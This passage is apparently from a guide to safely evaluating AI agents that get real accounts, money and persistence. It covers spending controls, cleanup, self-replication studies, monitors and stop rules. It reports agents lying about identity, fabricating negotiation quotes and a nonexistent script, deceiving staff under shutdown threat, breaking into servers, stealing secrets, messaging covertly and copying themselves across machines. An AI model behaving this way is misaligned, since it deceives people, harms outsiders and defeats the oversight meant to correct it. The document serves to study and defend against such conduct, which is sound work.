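Mock services are the safest option. An evaluator can build a sign-up page and see whether the agent enters an invented name or claims to be human. But the test won't show whether a real service would have stopped the agent, unless the evaluator copied details such as PyPI's list of blocked email providers.

**Accounts that the tester owns** let an agent use a real service without registering. The tester should label each account as belonging to an AI agent under test and include the testing organisation's name and contact details. The label makes the test less realistic, since people may respond differently to a machine. It also protects only people who see it, so the agent's messages should carry the same notice.

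**Services that have consented** can set aside a test area, warn their fraud teams and close accounts quickly. But their consent doesn't cover their users. Futurism describes a man named Rogers who took a job delivering flowers through RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people. He stopped replying after he discovered that the job was a marketing stunt for an AI company. The agent sent him 10 follow-up messages, as often as every half hour, and then began emailing his work address. Rogers felt misled and harassed, even though he was using a site built for AI customers.

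A tester can't count on a platform to prevent this. In its *Global Terms of Service*, Taskrabbit disclaims any control over its users' integrity or communications. In the 2023 test of GPT-4, a researcher had to suggest the site and do the browsing, but agents can now reach such sites without much help. Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with the company's founders, Axel Backlund describes asking its office agent to make some money. The agent, which had a phone number and no limits on email or spending, immediately signed up to Taskrabbit as both a worker and a customer, looking for price differences to exploit.

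**Human approval of each registration** works on any service. The approver should see which service the agent wants to join, the details it plans to enter, its reason, and the accounts it already has. Without the list of existing accounts, the approver could miss that a harmless-looking email account is part of a longer series of registrations. Agents register far less often than they run commands, so the workload is manageable. If 1,000 runs involve two registrations each, and each registration takes a minute to review, the total is about 33 hours.

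Andon Labs has used the same kind of review for email. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), a customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget asked a vending machine agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent tried to email the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to propose a licensing partnership, but a human reviewer stopped the message.

Approvers also need to read the service's terms. Many services forbid automated sign-ups or require accurate personal details, so the tester may need the provider's written permission first. If a service asks for a passport, the agent can't pass the check honestly, and an employee who lends their own identity may be held responsible for what the agent does. It is usually better to stop there and record that the agent reached the check. If someone completes the check for the agent, testers should note this in the results,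 because the run no longer shows that the agent could register unaided.

### The people on the other side

False identities can harm people even when the tester has authorised the account. In AISI's July test, an agent used them to pressure a software maintainer. An agent can also mislead people without inventing a name. Andon Labs let an agent called Luna run a real shop in San Francisco and hire staff. Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna chose not to tell some applicants it was an AI when it judged that telling them would make them less likely to take the job.

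Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs itself employs the two workers Luna hired, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. This protects the workers from some of the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect applicants who gave up their time for an interview without knowing who was interviewing them.

Sometimes an agent's false claims about itself seem to come from confusion. In 2025, an agent running a shop in Anthropic's office claimed it had signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning, it told customers it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode, but notes that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive. For instance, the agent had been told it was using email when it was using the chat service Slack.

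The prompt should therefore require the agent to identify itself as an AI when it first contacts someone, and forbid it from claiming to be human. Someone also needs to check its messages, since the agent may break the rule by mistake. If the evaluation measures deception, the evaluator should recruit people who agree to take part.

### Play money in Vending-Bench

Andon Labs released the first version of Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business, in February 2025. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, the agent manages stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to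 *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

Each agent starts with $500. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, so Opus 4.6 reached about 13% of that.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run vending machines in the same place and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in results from August 2026, at $11,182, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. This score isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because competition changes the prices an agent can charge.

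Opus 5 earned some of its money dishonestly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 pricing truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. It once identified price fixing as a possible breach of US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

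Evaluators should therefore not use profit alone to decide whether an agent is ready for real money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next model as a step back towards the earlier ones. A gate based on the final balance would have favoured the models that withheld customers' refunds. A better gate would also count the refunds each agent owed and paid, the false statements it made and the agreements it broke.

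Play money keeps outsiders safe, but a simulation can provoke strange behaviour if it leaves out an ordinary option. In the first version of Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close its business, but the simulation didn't allow this and kept charging a $2 daily fee. The agent reported the charges to the FBI as cybercrime, and its messages grew more frantic when nobody replied. An evaluator who sees such behaviour should check whether the agent had a sensible way to stop or ask for help.

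### Real money in Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea in a real shop with Project Vend. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small refrigerator and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock and set the prices. It could search the real web, but its email tool could not send real messages. Andon Labs staff received its emails and acted as a wholesaler, without telling the agent.

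Claudius lost money. It gave away products, sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. A limit on purchases would not have prevented that mistake, which affected incoming payments.

Andon Labs had built the shop's software in about three days, mostly by replacing the simulated parts of Vending-Bench. Backlund says the company expected the agent to study sales and adjust its range of snacks. Instead, most of what happened resulted from employees asking for unusual items and arguing for discounts.

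In the second phase, Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and had a web browser to compare suppliers. *Project Vend* (2025) explains that Anthropic still gave Claudius no way to pay, so that a person would check every purchase. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of this improvement to better tools and to a rule that Claudius must research prices and delivery times before making an offer.

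People could still manipulate the agent. Retail Customer Experience reports that when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters run the test in their newsroom, the reporters persuaded the agent to give products away and to buy a PlayStation and a live fish. Tests with friendly customers may therefore be poor evidence of how an agent will behave when strangers try to exploit it.

Andon Labs later let Claudius buy from Amazon by itself and gave Luna a payment card. The table shows how responsibility for payments changed.

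| Test | Money | Who makes the payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated, starting at $500 | The agent | Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 |
| Project Vend, first phase | Real | Andon Labs, acting as wholesaler | The shop lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase | Real | A person, after checking the purchase | Weeks with losses largely disappeared |
| Luna's shop | Real, with a $100,000 budget | The agent, with staff approving significant purchases | Not yet profitable at the time of the interview |

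Neither company describes results that an agent had to achieve before it got more control over money, although this looks like a staged expansion. Lukas Petersson, the other founder of Andon Labs, says the company chooses projects largely by what would be fun. The tests are still useful to evaluators because they show how particular payment controls fail.

### Controls on payments

Evaluators can cap spending by giving each run its own prepaid card. One agent then can't spend another's budget, and evaluators can trace every charge to a run.

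Requiring approval only for purchases above a set sum saves staff time, and Moneywise reports that Andon Labs requires it for Luna's significant purchases. An agent can avoid approval, deliberately or not, by making many small purchases. If purchases under $50 need no approval, an agent can spend $980 in twenty purchases of $49, so the evaluator also needs to limit total spending. Small purchases can also be foolish. Willison (2026) notes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the agent running Andon Labs' café there ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove.

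The approver should not be a copy of the agent. In Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic added an AI manager called Seymour Cash to make Claudius stricter about money. Seymour rejected more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that the two agents used the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses.

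Approval also has to come before the payment goes through. Seymour once told Claudius not to buy something, but Claudius had already started the checkout and finished it before reading the message. If the card itself had required approval, it would not have mattered when Claudius read the message.

Evaluators also can't rely on an agent's description of its own controls, so they should check the card's settings and transaction records. A vending machine agent running on GPT-5 told Andon Labs that it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping cart and then waited for a person to place the order. The script did not exist, but the agent gave it a name and a list of inputs, and did not admit making it up even when staff threatened to shut the agent down.

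Waiting for approval can affect an agent's behaviour. Andon Labs handled refunds manually, and when staff were slow to respond, an AI manager wrote about a "nuclear payment" crisis and created many useless notes and tasks. Testers who require human approval should tell the agent how long a reply may take and what it can do in the meantime.

Reversible payments make it easier to recover from a mistake. A tester can use a seller that accepts returns, or arrange for a company to hold the money until someone confirms the purchase. Disputing a card payment is less suitable because it takes money from a seller who may have done nothing wrong. Cryptocurrency payments usually can't be reversed without the recipient's cooperation. Even a full refund can't undo what an agent did with a server it rented for an hour.

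### What a spending cap leaves out

The total loss from a run can be written as

total loss = money spent + commitments made + harm to outsiders.

A cap limits only the first of these. In the PyPI incident, the agent spent nothing, yet its package ran on 15 real systems.

Agents can also promise far more than they can spend. One of Andon Labs' vending machine agents offered $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for 1,000 of these, the agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of his new credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent cancelled the orders after asking Andon Labs for guidance, but an outside customer might have insisted that the company honour them.

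A commitment can be unlawful even when the sum is small. During Project Vend, Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total, when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also began negotiating to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A rule requiring approval only above a set amount could have allowed both.

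Evaluators therefore need separate rules for contracts, credit, refunds and hiring. The simplest rule for an early stage is that the agent can propose any of these, but only a person can agree to them.

Evaluators also need to restrict what the agent can buy. A $20 cap may cover a phone number or a few hours on a rented server, either of which could lead to more damage than the loss of $20. A phone number lets the agent join services that verify users by phone, and a rented server can keep running after the evaluator has shut down the sandbox. A short list of approved sellers and products helps, but the evaluator should treat anything on it as a new form of access.

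## Letting agents persist between runs

A rented server that outlives the sandbox is one example of persistence, which takes five main forms.

| Form | Example | How the evaluator ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory between runs | Notes that the harness loads at the start of the agent's next run | Delete the notes or stop loading them |
| Leftovers on outside services | An account, an uploaded file or a scheduled job | Find each one and remove it through the service |
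| State shared between agents | A folder that every agent can read and change | Reset the folder, and look for other places where agents can write |
| Unattended running | A program that works overnight with nobody watching | Stop the program and everything it started |
| Copies on other machines | A model and its harness, installed on a second server | Find and disable every copy |

An evaluator can deliberately give agents memory and shared state, and let them run unattended. Agents may also leave things behind or make copies without permission, as when agents in AISI's July test left accounts that later agents used. Evaluators therefore have to check for persistence even when they haven't granted any.

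### Why earlier results stop applying

Resetting the sandbox after every run makes 200 runs 200 separate attempts by the same agent. If agents can keep notes between runs, the last one starts with whatever the first 199 wrote down. The runs are then no longer independent, which weakens the statistics behind a gate, and later agents can use what earlier ones discovered.

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of the sandbox in any run, and the evaluator carries out 1,000 runs in sequence. If every run starts clean, an average of one run involves an escape. If every agent reads its predecessors' notes and uses any way out they describe, the first discovery affects all later runs. For *N* runs and a chance *p* of discovery in each, the average number of runs with an escape rises from *Np* to

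*N* − (1 − *p*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*) / *p*,

which is about 368 in this example. Agents at OpenAI shared discoveries in a similar way through their unauthorised message board.

Memory can also make an agent more skilled. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe experiments at Anthropic on whether AI models can spread between cheap household devices. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, when an agent got stuck installing a model on unfamiliar hardware, a new agent took over with its error logs, notes and record of failed strategies. The first generation of agents, running on the small model Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded 45% of the time. Later generations succeeded between 61% and 84% of the time without any retraining of the model. A score from runs without memory can therefore be far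 below what an agent with memory would achieve.

Memory can also change how an agent behaves. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents with and without a memory of past cases. Agents with memory repeated shortcuts that had worked before, such as offering unauthorised refunds. With memory, the rate of unsafe responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 40% to 100% in sales tasks and from 0% to 100% in customer service. A warning in the prompt reduced the rate in sales tasks to zero but left the rate in customer service at 100%.

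Memory can also improve an agent's conduct. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite their own standing instructions. They then gave one agent's revised instructions to four models and tested the models with web pages containing hidden malicious commands. The attacks succeeded 3 to 20 percentage points less often than before. Many popular posts on the site discussed safety, which may explain the improvement. An evaluator can't use runs without memory to predict whether memory will improve or worsen an agent's conduct.

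### What RepliBench measured

The most serious form of persistence is an agent that copies itself and keeps the copies running. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, released in 2025, tests the abilities this would require. AISI identified them with a version of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. It arrived at 20 families of tasks in four areas:

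- **Obtaining resources:** getting money or computing power, for example by signing up for Amazon's cloud service or passing an identity check with a forged ID card and selfie.
- **Obtaining weights:** copying a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from a protected server.
- **Replicating:** installing working copies of the agent across a network, where each copy must be able to do the same.
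- **Persisting:** keeping control of the new machines and avoiding human control, for example by building a system that sends them commands.

AISI ran every task in a sandbox and, where it could, simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers. The sign-up task, for instance, used simulated email and text message checks. On real services, agents would have opened accounts dishonestly and shown forged documents to companies.

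The best of the seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used the hardest versions. The score was pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a pass@10 of 50% requires a success rate *s* per attempt of only

*s* = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%.

A model could therefore "pass" a family while failing at it more than nine times in ten. This is still a sensible measure of risk for a persistent agent, which can keep trying.

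Models handled cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency well. They all failed the identity check and had trouble setting up copies that would keep running. Some claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and some noticed the simulation and refused to continue, so low scores did not always mean a lack of skill.

AISI tested the steps separately, reasoning that a model that can't perform all of them probably can't replicate, but that success on every step would not prove that a model could combine them. The scores are now mainly of historical interest. According to TakeoverBench's page of *RepliBench* results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored 68%, and 13 months have passed without an update.

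### Studies in which models copied themselves

More recent studies have joined the steps together. They gave agents very different kinds of access, which affects what their results mean.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put an agent on one server and told it to break into another and install a model there, along with the harness and the software needed to run them. The target had a suitable graphics processor, one easily exploited weakness and no defences. Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights are public, produced a working copy of itself in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. The Claude models run on their developer's servers and can't copy their own weights, so they had to install a Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 81%, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier.

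The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B on a virtual machine in Canada with a single prompt. It broke into a machine in the US and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy there then reached a machine in India. The sequence took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per step. At that speed, the chain could have taken about nine steps during a tester's eight-hour absence if more targets had been available. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still able to attack.

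Zhou and Freeman used weaker hardware. An agent running on GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, had to spread across an isolated network of eight emulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and, according to 华尔街见闻, seven in the fifth. The model it installed was Llama 3.1 8B, which is much smaller than GLM-5.2. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the devices' debugging connection required no login, so the researchers call the results an upper bound. The researchers write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", but they expect models with under 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if such models keep improving at their past rate.

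| Study | Access the agent had | What it did not have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2025, as described by Air and colleagues | Direct access to the target machine | Break in |
| Liu and colleagues | Permission to start services on a group of machines | Break in, or assemble the software for a copy |
| Air and colleagues | A network connection to a weak server with suitable hardware | Find hardware, or get past active defences |
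| Zhou and Freeman | A network of devices with an open debugging connection | Get past a login |

The main objection is that researchers told the agents to copy themselves and gave them easy targets. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, an AI specialist at HIM Business School, described Air and colleagues' system as "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling", according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. A worm is a program that spreads between computers on its own. Air and colleagues accept part of this objection, saying they measured capability and not whether a model would seek to replicate.

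Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring propensity by telling agents to keep a service available while an automatic process kept shutting parts of it down. Claude Sonnet 4 started extra copies of the service in every trial, and in 40% of trials it set up a separate service that the process would not shut down. The instruction did not mention copying, but copying was an obvious way to follow it, so evaluators can learn little from the result about whether an agent would copy itself for reasons of its own.

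The published success rates also exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs in which it cooperated (19%), but it refused in another 77, so its success rate across all 124 runs was 7%. Excluding refusals makes sense in a test of capability, but the rate across all runs is a better guide to what the unmodified model will do.

The objection about easy targets has weakened, because AISI's December results on its Zero Energy range suggest that the strongest models can break into much harder systems. But those models' weights are not public, so the models would have to steal their own weights before they could copy themselves. None of these four studies shows a model keeping its copies running while defenders try to remove them. Copying is also easy to notice, since the weight file in Air and colleagues' experiment was about 119 gigabytes.

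Some open-weight models can therefore copy themselves onto vulnerable machines when told to, but it is unclear whether they could survive outside a laboratory. Even a low success rate is a concern if an agent can run for a long time. In the controlled tests, copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of their attempts to copy themselves onto the next machine. Continued spread requires each copy to produce more than one further copy on average, which would take 12 attempts at that rate. An evaluator can prevent this by ending each run after one attempt, but leaving the agent running overnight may allow it.

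### Cleaning up after a run

Evaluators can restrict persistence by resetting the environment, searching for anything the agent left behind, and setting limits in advance. The replication studies measured how agents spread, so they provide little evidence of how well these controls work. Evaluators should test the controls before relying on them.

**Wiping state.** The safest way to wipe a sandbox is to destroy it and build the next one from a clean image. Deleting the agent's notes is not enough. Liu and colleagues found that agents using OpenClaw, an open-source harness, stored what they learned in new files, logs, program code and their own instructions. The evaluator also has to reset any outside systems the agent can write to, such as package services. If the stage is meant to test memory, the evaluator can save a copy of the sandbox after each run and start several later runs from it.

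To find what an agent has left behind after a run, evaluators need a record of every registration, upload and purchase. They should take this from network logs, inboxes and card statements rather than from what the agent reports. Giving each run a separate email address helps, because many services send a message when someone registers. If the agent registered with an email address it obtained on its own, the network log may be the only evidence. Evaluators should remove each item and then check from another computer that it is gone.

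Passwords, access keys and rented machines should expire soon after the run is due to end, perhaps after 26 hours for a 24-hour run. The service provider should enforce this, because an agent that controls a machine could cancel a timer on it. In July, AISI contained its agents within roughly an hour of discovering what they were doing, but their out-of-scope actions had begun three days earlier. Expiry dates would not have closed the accounts that the agents themselves had registered.

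A limit on the number of agents has to include helpers and copies. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, the first agent started a second one in the background to do the copying. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, one agent ordered eight copies of its service and immediately repeated the order. A quota that the agent can't change would have blocked the extra copies.

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, revoking the access key stops every agent that uses the key, but it doesn't stop a different model that an agent has installed elsewhere. Some agents in Air and colleagues' study downloaded model weights from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it. If an allowlist includes a site that hosts models, an agent could download a replacement that the tester can't switch off.

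To tear down a test, the tester should first cut the network connection and revoke all credentials, then save the transcripts, logs and disks as evidence, and only then delete the machines and storage. They should then confirm that the old credentials fail, compare the provider's list of machines with their own, and watch for unexpected traffic or charges for several days. A colleague can test this procedure beforehand by hiding ten leftovers for the team to find, such as a background program, a scheduled job and a spare account. If the team finds only eight, it is not ready to let agents persist between runs.

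### When to open persistence

Persistence on real systems should usually come last because the other stages depend on the evaluator being able to reset the test. If an agent misuses an account in one of those stages, the evaluator can close the account and repair the set-up before the next run. But if the agent has memory or copies elsewhere, the problem may continue after the repair. Kinniment and colleagues warned in 2023 that limiting what a system can do may become much harder once it can replicate and adapt by itself.

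Evaluators also have good reason to test persistence early, in a closed network. If notes can raise an agent's success rate from 45% to 84%, an evaluator who first allows notes in the last stage may find that the agent was too capable for the access it already had. Tests without memory may also underestimate the risk after release, because people who misuse a model will not wipe its memory between attempts. In a closed network with a fixed number of machines, evaluators can study memory, shared state and copying without exposing outsiders, provided the network really is closed.

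The illustrative website-hosting sequence allows persistence in the closed rehearsal and again in the last stage. Evaluators who follow it should delete the agent's memory from the closed test before opening the network. Otherwise, the agent will start the next stage with notes on any weaknesses it found in the sandbox.

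## Stop criteria and who applies them

A clean-up plan helps only after someone has decided to stop, and people can get that decision wrong even with good information. On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged a machine that was scanning others on the research network. Staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, which were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff advised against stopping the run because they thought it was unnecessary. Eight days later, OpenAI took the service offline after the agents had overloaded it.

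With a written rule to end the evaluation if separate runs made contact, the staff would not have had to make that judgement. Evaluators also have to decide who applies such rules.

### Three levels of stopping

Ending a run stops one agent's attempt at one task, and the other runs continue. This is enough when the agent broke a rule but the environment worked as planned.

Holding a stage means pausing current runs and starting no new ones. Evaluators should do this for any fault that could affect other runs, such as a hole in the sandbox, a false statement in the prompt or a monitor that has stopped reporting. They then fix the fault and repeat the environment checks.

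Halting the evaluation ends every run at every stage and revokes the agents' credentials. This is the right response when an agent has affected someone outside the test, when agents in separate runs have worked together, or when a command to stop has failed.

A halt may also have to extend beyond the evaluation. The evaluator should stop the model wherever else it is running if the model caused the problem, and every model that uses the environment has to stop if the environment caused it. OpenAI faced both problems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access, which stopping the first model alone would not have prevented.

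By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down everything running on the original family of models, but six days later they found another version still in use. An evaluator therefore needs a current list of where each model is running before an emergency begins. Responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

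### Triggers for each affordance

Some acts should end a run the first time they happen, because they could harm an outsider or are hard to undo. Others often have innocent explanations, so evaluators can count them and act only if they become common. The table gives examples for stages in which the affordance is closed or limited.

| Affordance | Ends the run at the first occurrence | Counted across runs | Calls for a wider stop |
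|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Contact with an undeclared host, or a blocked attempt to attack or log in to one | Blocked requests for ordinary pages on undeclared sites | An undeclared host answers: hold the stage, because other runs may have the same opening |
| Accounts | An attempted registration that the stage does not allow, or a false identity | Visits to a sign-up page without submitting anything | The agent has an account that the tester cannot close: halt the evaluation |
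| Payment | Any payment attempt while payment is closed, or later an attempt to use money the tester did not supply | Purchases that the card declines because they exceed the cap | A charge gets past the cap: hold the stage |
| Persistence | An attempt to outlive the run, such as scheduling a program to start after it ends | Notes saved outside the assigned folder | Something keeps running after the stop command: halt the evaluation |

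In AISI's July test, the Mythos 5 agent created a GitHub account before it approached the maintainer, according to the technical report that Willison quotes. A rule that ended the run at the first attempt to register an account would have stopped the agent before it contacted the maintainer.

Counted acts need a limit, and evaluators can base it on the rehearsal. Suppose 2% of rehearsal runs included a blocked request for an undeclared page. The evaluator should then expect about four such runs in a stage of 200. The chance of seeing ten or more is less than 1% if the underlying rate has not changed, so ten would be a reasonable point to hold the stage and investigate. The evaluator should count runs rather than requests, because one stuck agent can repeat the same request hundreds of times.

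The main drawback of stopping at the first occurrence is lost information. If a run ends when the agent submits a registration form, the evaluator doesn't learn whether the agent could have finished registering. But the evaluator can save the agent's state at that point and continue the run in a simulation. This gives weaker evidence than a real registration would, but it doesn't affect anyone outside the test.

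### How long detection and stopping took in 2026

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, AISI's incident report and Anthropic's July review.

| Case | Activity began | When staff noticed | How they noticed | Time from noticing to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service | 26 June, when agents gained administrator access | 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Eight days until OpenAI took the service offline |
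| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 8 July, when agents regained internet access | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to the package service | 5 hours 34 minutes until OpenAI began stopping runs |
| AISI's cyber range | 25 July | 28 July | General security monitoring flagged traffic through the Tor network | Within one hour for all runs |
| Anthropic's runs at Irregular | April, for the earliest of the three incidents | 23 July | Staff reviewed old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed its breach | The same day for all cyber evaluations |

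In the last three cases, evaluators took much longer to notice the activity than to stop it. OpenAI took 11 days to notice, AISI took three days, and Anthropic took about three months. Evaluators in this position would gain more from watching runs live than from a faster shutdown procedure. The June alert at OpenAI is the exception, because staff noticed the activity within about a day and then let it continue.

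These times are a poor measure of how well each organisation responded. AISI had to deal with 122 runs of one evaluation, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI's responders also had to work out which evaluation had caused the alert. Anthropic was reading transcripts of finished runs, so stopping could not have limited those incidents.

The delay at OpenAI on 19 July still mattered. At 14:43 UTC, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the security tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59, they had full control of a machine that the package service ran on. An agent with access to the monitoring system might be able to silence it, so evaluators should treat missing monitoring data as a reason to hold the stage.

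### The rules adopted since

Anthropic's new classifier can stop a run without waiting for a person. It is meant to detect aggressive probing of the test environment, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. Anthropic says that when the classifier detects one of these, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts someone. Ending the task matters because an agent can try again if only its action is blocked, as Mythos 5 did when Anthropic replayed parts of the PyPI incident.

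Those triggers might not cover a stage with real accounts or money. At that stage, internet access is expected, and an agent can register under a false name on a permitted website without escaping containment. Evaluators who give an agent accounts or money also need to give the monitor rules for using them.

OpenAI still relies mainly on people to decide when to stop. Its monitors examine agents' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) reports that this applies to training runs as well as evaluations.

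The rule makes stopping the default when responders are unsure. On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have needed proof that the alert was false to let it continue. If the rule had covered the alert on 19 July, the pause would have been due at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the secrets.

Half an hour is still long enough for an agent to cause a breach. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, and three minutes later one of the company's servers returned confidential settings. A person responding to an alert can limit how far an attack spreads, but preventing the first breach requires a control that acts before the command runs.

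OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but investigators had used hindsight to improve the monitoring of this kind of behaviour, and a different kind of incident could be harder to detect.

OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond, and on tools that can halt all work involving a particular model, task or type of agent. In the long term, it aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) says that in September the company was introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. Such a process could help warnings like the one in late May reach the people who need them.

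### Why most alarms will be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real violations are rare. Suppose violations occur in exactly 1 in 10,000 runs, the upper limit that Irregular gives for its own incidents, and a monitor catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of clean runs. In 10,000 runs, the evaluator should expect:

true alarms = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10

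share of alarms that are true = 0.99 / (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9%

About one alarm in eleven is therefore true. If violations occur in only 1 in 100,000 runs, about one alarm in a hundred is true. A monitor can also miss a violation, so a run without an alarm may still contain one.

Eleven alarms are easy to handle. If each takes half an hour to investigate, the total is five and a half hours of work. Keeping false alarms down to 0.1% of runs is much harder, because a monitor may judge every action separately. If a run has 200 actions, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions independently of one another, the share of clean runs with at least one false alarm is

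1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

That would produce about 1,800 false alarms in 10,000 runs, or 900 hours of work if each takes half an hour. To keep false alarms to 0.1% of runs, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 200,000 harmless actions. Most existing tools probably fall far short of this in cyber evaluations, since Irregular finds that they flag most of the attacks an agent is supposed to carry out.

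**A second check** can remove many false alarms before they reach a person. The technology news site tbreak describes such a system at OpenAI. Classifiers inspect samples of a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. If a second check cleared 90% of the false alarms in the first example and kept 95% of the true ones, about one false alarm and 0.94 true ones would remain. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would then be true. The improvement would be smaller if the same misleading evidence caused errors in both checks.

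**Tripwires** are another way to make alarms more reliable. An evaluator might leave a fake password in the environment that no legitimate task requires, and raise an alarm if an agent uses it. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a violation, and the tripwire catches only 30% of violations but raises a false alarm in just 1 in 100,000 clean runs. Then 10,000 runs would produce an average of 0.3 true alarms and 0.1 false ones, so three-quarters of the alarms would be true. A tripwire can't replace a monitor that catches more violations, but its alarms are a much better reason for a drastic response.

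Given these numbers, single runs and the whole evaluation probably need different stopping rules. Evaluators can let a monitor end single runs automatically, because they would lose only ten clean runs in 10,000. Halting the whole evaluation at every alarm would interrupt it about once every 900 runs, and staff would soon want to switch the monitor off. An automatic halt should require stronger evidence, such as a tripwire or a network record showing that an agent reached an outside system. For weaker evidence, the stage can pause automatically if nobody responds in time.

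Automatic stops can also distort the results. The runs a monitor stops by mistake are likely to be those in which the agent was most inventive or aggressive, so dropping them could make the model look less capable. The evaluator should report these runs separately and calculate the score twice, counting them first as failures and then as successes. If an agent succeeds in 300 of 1,000 runs and a monitor stops 20 of the others before they finish, the success rate is between 30% and 32%.

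### Staffing

An evaluation that runs day and night needs someone available to respond at all times. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes at least four full-time staff, before allowing for holidays or illness. An evaluator who can't provide this should run the riskier stages only when someone is working, or have the system pause them automatically.

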